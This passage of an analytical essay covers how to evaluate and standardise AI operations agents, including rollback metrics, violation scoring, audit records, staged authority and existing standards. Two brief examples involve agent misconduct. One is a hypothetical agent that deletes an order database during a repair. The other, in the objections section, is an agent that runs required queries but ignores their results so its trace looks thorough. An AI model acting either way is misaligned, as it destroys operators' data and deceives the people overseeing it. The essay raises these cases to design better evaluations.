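In the first, an agent introduces the same network change 40 times in a sandbox. The change edits an access control list, the rules that decide which traffic may pass through a device. In 20 trials the researchers plant a fault that makes the canary (the small part of the system that gets the change first) perform worse. The other 20 are healthy. A rollback starts in 18 of the harmful trials and two of the healthy ones:

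Trigger recall = 18/20 = 0.90

False-rollback rate = 2/20 = 0.10

The overall rollback rate of 50% (20 out of 40) is uninformative by itself, because an agent that decided by coin toss would have about the same rate.

With so few trials, both results are imprecise. The 95% interval is about 70% to 97% for recall and 3% to 30% for false rollbacks. The even split between harmful and healthy trials also makes the agent look more useful than it might be in practice. If the shop made 1,000 releases and 20 were harmful, an agent with these rates would catch 18 of the harmful releases but also roll back 98 healthy ones, so 84% of its rollbacks would be mistakes. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious a needless rollback is.

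A rollback can also start but not finish on time. If two of the 18 rollbacks missed the 60-second deadline, only 16 of the 20 harmful changes were rolled back in time. Bilal and colleagues would report the completion rate and the recovery times separately.

The second example measures whether an agent knows when to stop. It uses 100 recorded incidents. Half contain enough evidence to find the cause, and the other half lack one required kind of telemetry. The agent stops or escalates in 42 of the 50 cases with insufficient evidence and in six of the 50 with sufficient evidence:

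StopScore = Pr(stop | insufficient evidence) − Pr(stop | sufficient evidence) = 42/50 − 6/50 = 0.72

The score can range from −1 to 1, and an agent that always stops or never stops scores 0. But very different agents can share a score. An agent that stopped in all 50 insufficient cases and 14 sufficient ones would also get 0.72, as would one that stopped in 36 insufficient cases and no sufficient ones. The second agent reaches a conclusion without enough evidence 14 times and the first never does, so the first is safer if the agent can roll back a live service. A study should therefore publish the stopping rates for both kinds of case.

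It is hard to label which incidents lack enough evidence to diagnose. Removing an incident's traces doesn't necessarily make it unsolvable, because a skilled engineer might find the cause from metrics alone. Someone other than the agent's developers has to decide which incidents lack that evidence, and engineers may disagree.

### Safety violations and averages

An average can hide a serious violation. Suppose agent A repairs 90 of 100 incidents but deletes the order database during one of them, and agent B repairs 85 and commits no violations. If a benchmark averages the repair rate with the share of incidents free of violations, A scores 94.5% and B scores 92.5%, even though a shop would choose B.

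A larger penalty for violations would not solve the problem. Bilal and colleagues propose scoring a trace by adding up the value of each step and subtracting its cost and a penalty for violations. They warn that an agent with enough useful steps could outweigh the penalty, so they would also report violations separately. SRE-Marathon's halving rule has this weakness, because an agent that repaired every fault but attempted a forbidden operation would still score 50, above the best result so far.

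*The CASE Framework* proposes an index for companies that gives most of the weight to the weakest of four governance layers. This makes it harder, for example, to offset poor human oversight with good monitoring. The index is better suited to setting a company's own priorities than to deciding whether one agent may act, because the other layers still affect the score.

The simplest rule is to treat a serious violation as a failure regardless of what else the agent achieved. The operator has to list in advance which violations are serious, since exceeding a query limit by one is much less serious than deleting a database. A study should also separate attempted violations from executed ones. If the gate blocked ten forbidden rollbacks, customers were safe, but the agent could do harm if the gate fails.

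### What to report and what to record

Bilal and colleagues suggest a minimum reporting card for every paper on operations agents. The right-hand column applies it to the checkout agent.

| Item on the card | Entry for the checkout agent |
|---|---|
| Data and splits | Which incidents the team used, how it separated development cases from test cases, and any overlap |
| Tools | Each tool's version, permissions and class |
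| Budgets | Limits on queries, time and rollbacks |
| Gates | Each check, and how often it refused an action |
| Trace logging | What the team recorded in each run |
| Drift tests | Results with missing telemetry, changed log formats and outdated runbooks |
| Cost and latency | Cost per incident, with typical and slowest times |

The first row of the card, if completed, would show whether an ITBench score came from 42 scenarios or 36. The card has no row for the margin of error, but the survey's separate protocol for reporting metrics covers it. Zhao and colleagues also want studies to record prompts, software versions, random seeds and the authority the agent actually exercised. They ask for the number of eligible incidents as well as the number attempted, because an agent can raise its success rate by leaving the hard cases to people.

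The card describes a study as a whole, but to compare individual runs, researchers also need common records of what happened in each. Bilal and colleagues outline five record formats and an audit log that links them.

| Record | Proposed contents |
|---|---|
| Tool call | Tool name and version, arguments, time, pointer to the result, error code |
| Evidence pointer | Source, origin, level of trust, age, and the exact query or row |
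| Diff | The proposed change, its scope and the systems it affects |
| Approval | The approver's role, the decision, and the material the approver saw |
| Rollback | Triggers, time limits, actions, and checks afterwards |
| Audit log | A linked sequence of prompts, policies, evidence, calls, changes, approvals and outcomes |

Each entry in the audit log includes a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so anyone who later alters an entry breaks the chain.

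The approval record could be particularly useful because, if an engineer approved a harmful rollback, investigators could check whether the database warning was on the screen at the time. However, the formats have no explicit field for which agent made a call or whose permissions it used. This matters because AWS and Google attribute actions differently. Zhao and colleagues propose that each tool declare its side effects and the identity under which it runs, which would supply most of the missing information.

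Full records also create a privacy problem, because the logs an agent reads may contain addresses and passwords. A company could share the records but keep private the data that the evidence pointers lead to. Outsiders could then check the order of the agent's steps, but they couldn't replay its diagnosis.

### Keeping benchmark scores comparable

Benchmark developers in other fields have already worked out maintenance rules that operations benchmarks could borrow.

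The first is to give every part that affects a score a version number. *BC-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents on business software, does this for its dataset, its execution environment and the program around the model. *WingBench* (2026), which tests agents that search for better wing designs, goes further by giving any rebuilt software environment its own fingerprint and keeping its results separate from the original ones. This would have helped with RCAEval's full and reduced tables of metrics. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) recommends showing the version next to the benchmark's name wherever anyone cites a score.

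Developers should also publish the oracle, including how it scores a run that breaks. WingBench counts a failed computation as a failure. BC-Bench treats a run with no submission as a fault in the workflow and doesn't count it against the agent. Both rules can be sensible, but they give different scores. If an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks and ten runs produce nothing, its score is 60% with those runs included and 67% without them.

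Each repeated run needs a fresh start. *MASEval* (2026), a framework for testing multi-agent systems, sets up the environment, tools and agents again for every repetition and collects a trace from each. For a live operations benchmark, that means rebuilding the whole service, which takes time.

Public tasks eventually end up in training data, so part of the test should stay hidden. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of benchmark saturation, suggests rotating hidden subsets. Developers can still publish the oracle, which is how they judge a repair, without revealing which faults they will inject. An independent party would have to run the hidden tasks, and agents that send data to an outside model may still expose them.

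When a benchmark changes, there needs to be a way to compare old scores with new ones. *DeepFact* (2026), a fact-checking benchmark that researchers revise over time, lets them either compare agents on a frozen version or regrade the agents' saved answers under the new rules. Regrading would work for written diagnoses but not for most live repairs, since a new check on the state of the service needs the service to be running.

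The last requirement is a rule for retiring the benchmark, set when it is created. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* suggests revising, expanding or retiring a test once the leading systems are statistically indistinguishable. That rule suits ranking agents well but is a poor guide to how much authority to give them. Even if every leading agent passes a test of routine rollbacks, an IT team still wants to know if a new model fails it. A test retired from ranking could therefore continue as a safety check.

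This distinction also affects how hard tests should be. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that the best models score between 0.1% and 10% when a benchmark launches, which leaves room for progress. An agent that passes 10% of rollback tests should not be allowed to perform rollbacks, so an operator also needs tests that a good agent is expected to pass almost every time.

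### Adding authority in stages

The contract sets out what must hold at a given level of authority, and Zhao and colleagues describe how an operator might get there. Before starting, the operator needs an accurate catalogue of its services, their versions and their owners. It then moves through four stages:

1. *Historical replay* compares the agent with simple rules, older diagnostic models and what engineers did at the time.
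2. *Shadow mode* lets the agent investigate live alerts while people keep all authority to make changes.
3. *Supervised actions* go ahead only with a preview, an approval and a way back.
4. *A bounded loop* lets the agent carry out a few reversible actions alone.

The first action should be frequent, reversible and easy to test automatically. Zhao and colleagues give the example of Narya, an earlier system that predicts failures in cloud machines and chooses from a fixed set of preventive measures. Its record includes nine production experiments and 15 months of measured outcomes. Narya doesn't use a language model, but it shows that an operator can measure the effect of automatic actions on a live service.

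They also list six questions to answer before an agent gains authority. An operator should establish:

- which systems and times each claim refers to;
- which tools the agent can call;
- which calls change something;
- how the agent expresses uncertainty or declines to answer;
- what confirms recovery and triggers a rollback;
- which kind of test supports the authority requested.

The sixth question fills a gap, because none of the contract's five parts records the test results that justified it. Neither list covers who can write to the agent's inputs, so the shop would have to add that from its threat model.

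A company can also reduce an agent's authority. Zhao and colleagues would return an agent to shadow mode if its unsupported actions increased or its telemetry changed. Zheng and colleagues designed their permission scale so that a company can lower an agent's level without reassessing its ability. *The CASE Framework* would make such reductions routine by tying autonomy to an error budget for the agent's decisions. For example, the shop might let the agent perform rollbacks on its own until it has made two poor decisions in a month. Someone would have to judge which decisions were poor, and do so quickly enough for the limit to matter.

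The path has no numerical threshold for promotion, and a single company may be unable to meet a strict one. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of rollbacks do harm, the shop would need about 300 harmless ones in a row. If it rolls back checkout 30 times a year, that would take ten years, and the agent would have changed many times by then. Pooling results from many companies would be faster, but only if they recorded rollbacks and harm in the same way. This is probably the best practical argument for a shared framework.

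### What existing standards supply

Much of the vocabulary already exists. The table covers established documents from five bodies, some of which Bilal and colleagues cite as building blocks.

| Body | What it supplies | What the shop would still have to specify |
|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry | Common conventions for logs, metrics and traces | Which fields customers can write, and which evidence a rollback requires |
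| Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) | Definitions for networks managed by stated goals, a framework for network telemetry, and NETCONF, a protocol for configuring devices | Equivalent controls for software releases |
| NIST | The AI Risk Management Framework, a vocabulary for identifying, measuring and monitoring risks | Limits and tests for each action |
| International Organization for Standardization (ISO) | ISO/IEC 42001, requirements for how an organisation manages AI | The authority of each agent |
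| TM Forum | Six levels of autonomy for network operations | The authority of each agent, and evidence that assessors agree |

NETCONF supports a confirmed commit, in which a device applies a new configuration but restores the old one unless it receives a confirmation within a set time. An agent that loses its connection halfway through a change therefore can't leave the device stuck with the new configuration. The shop could build its rollback tool on the same principle.

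For tool calls, Bilal and colleagues point to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and gNMI, an interface for reading and changing the settings of network devices. MCP servers can label a tool as read-only or destructive, but the protocol defines these labels as hints, so operators shouldn't rely on labels from untrusted servers.

According to *The CASE Framework*, NIST also leads an initiative on agent standards, which identifies the main difficulties as opaque chains of decisions, unexpected behaviour among groups of agents, and the limits of unaided human oversight. These are relevant to operations, but an assessor couldn't use the list to judge whether a particular rollback was acceptable.

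The established documents are therefore most helpful for telemetry, network changes and company-wide risk management. They are less helpful for connecting an agent's authority to the evidence for it, and they don't keep benchmark scores comparable. Bilal and colleagues think a universal standard is unlikely soon and prefer a small set of compatible records. That seems right, since the shop can adopt a common rollback record without replacing its deployment system.

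### Objections to standardising now

Some people may think standards are premature, because a standard written around today's agents could be obsolete before anyone adopts it, or could lock in a poor measure such as the stop score. AWS changed what its operations agent could do several times in 2026, and *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* observes that a benchmark's useful life has shrunk from years to months.

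This is a good argument against fixing scores and thresholds, which nobody has validated, but a weaker one against common records. Operators recorded changes, approvals and rollbacks long before language models, and will still need to whatever model they use next year. Zheng and colleagues similarly base autonomy levels on observable behaviour and decision-making authority, so that the levels remain usable when models change. The field could agree on records first and leave the scores open.

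Cost is a harder problem. MASEval reports that one benchmark run with a frontier model can cost tens of thousands of dollars, and stable results require several runs. It describes an algorithm, DISCO, that estimates an overall score to within about two percentage points from 1% of the tasks. This works for benchmarks with thousands of tasks, but 1% of SREGym's 90 problems is less than one problem. An estimate of the average would also miss rare violations, which operators most need to find.

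The better way to control costs is to match the requirements to what an agent can do. A summariser needs a short entry and no rollback tests. The full set of requirements would apply only to agents that change live systems, where a single bad outage could cost more than the tests. Vendors could also test common actions once and publish the results, so each customer would only have to test its own gates and settings. Small companies would struggle to do even that and may be better off keeping their agents read-only.

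The third objection is that companies will game any standard. An agent could satisfy the contract's evidence requirement by running every required query and ignoring the results. Its trace would look thorough even though it had decided on a rollback from the start. A vendor could also choose easy incidents or assess itself generously.

Hidden tasks and outside assessors would help with the second kind of gaming. For the first, researchers could use matched pairs of incidents that differ in one decisive fact. For example, the slow checkout could have one version where the slowdown starts after the release and another where it starts ten minutes before. An agent that rolls back in both cases made the query but didn't use the result, even if its trace looks complete.
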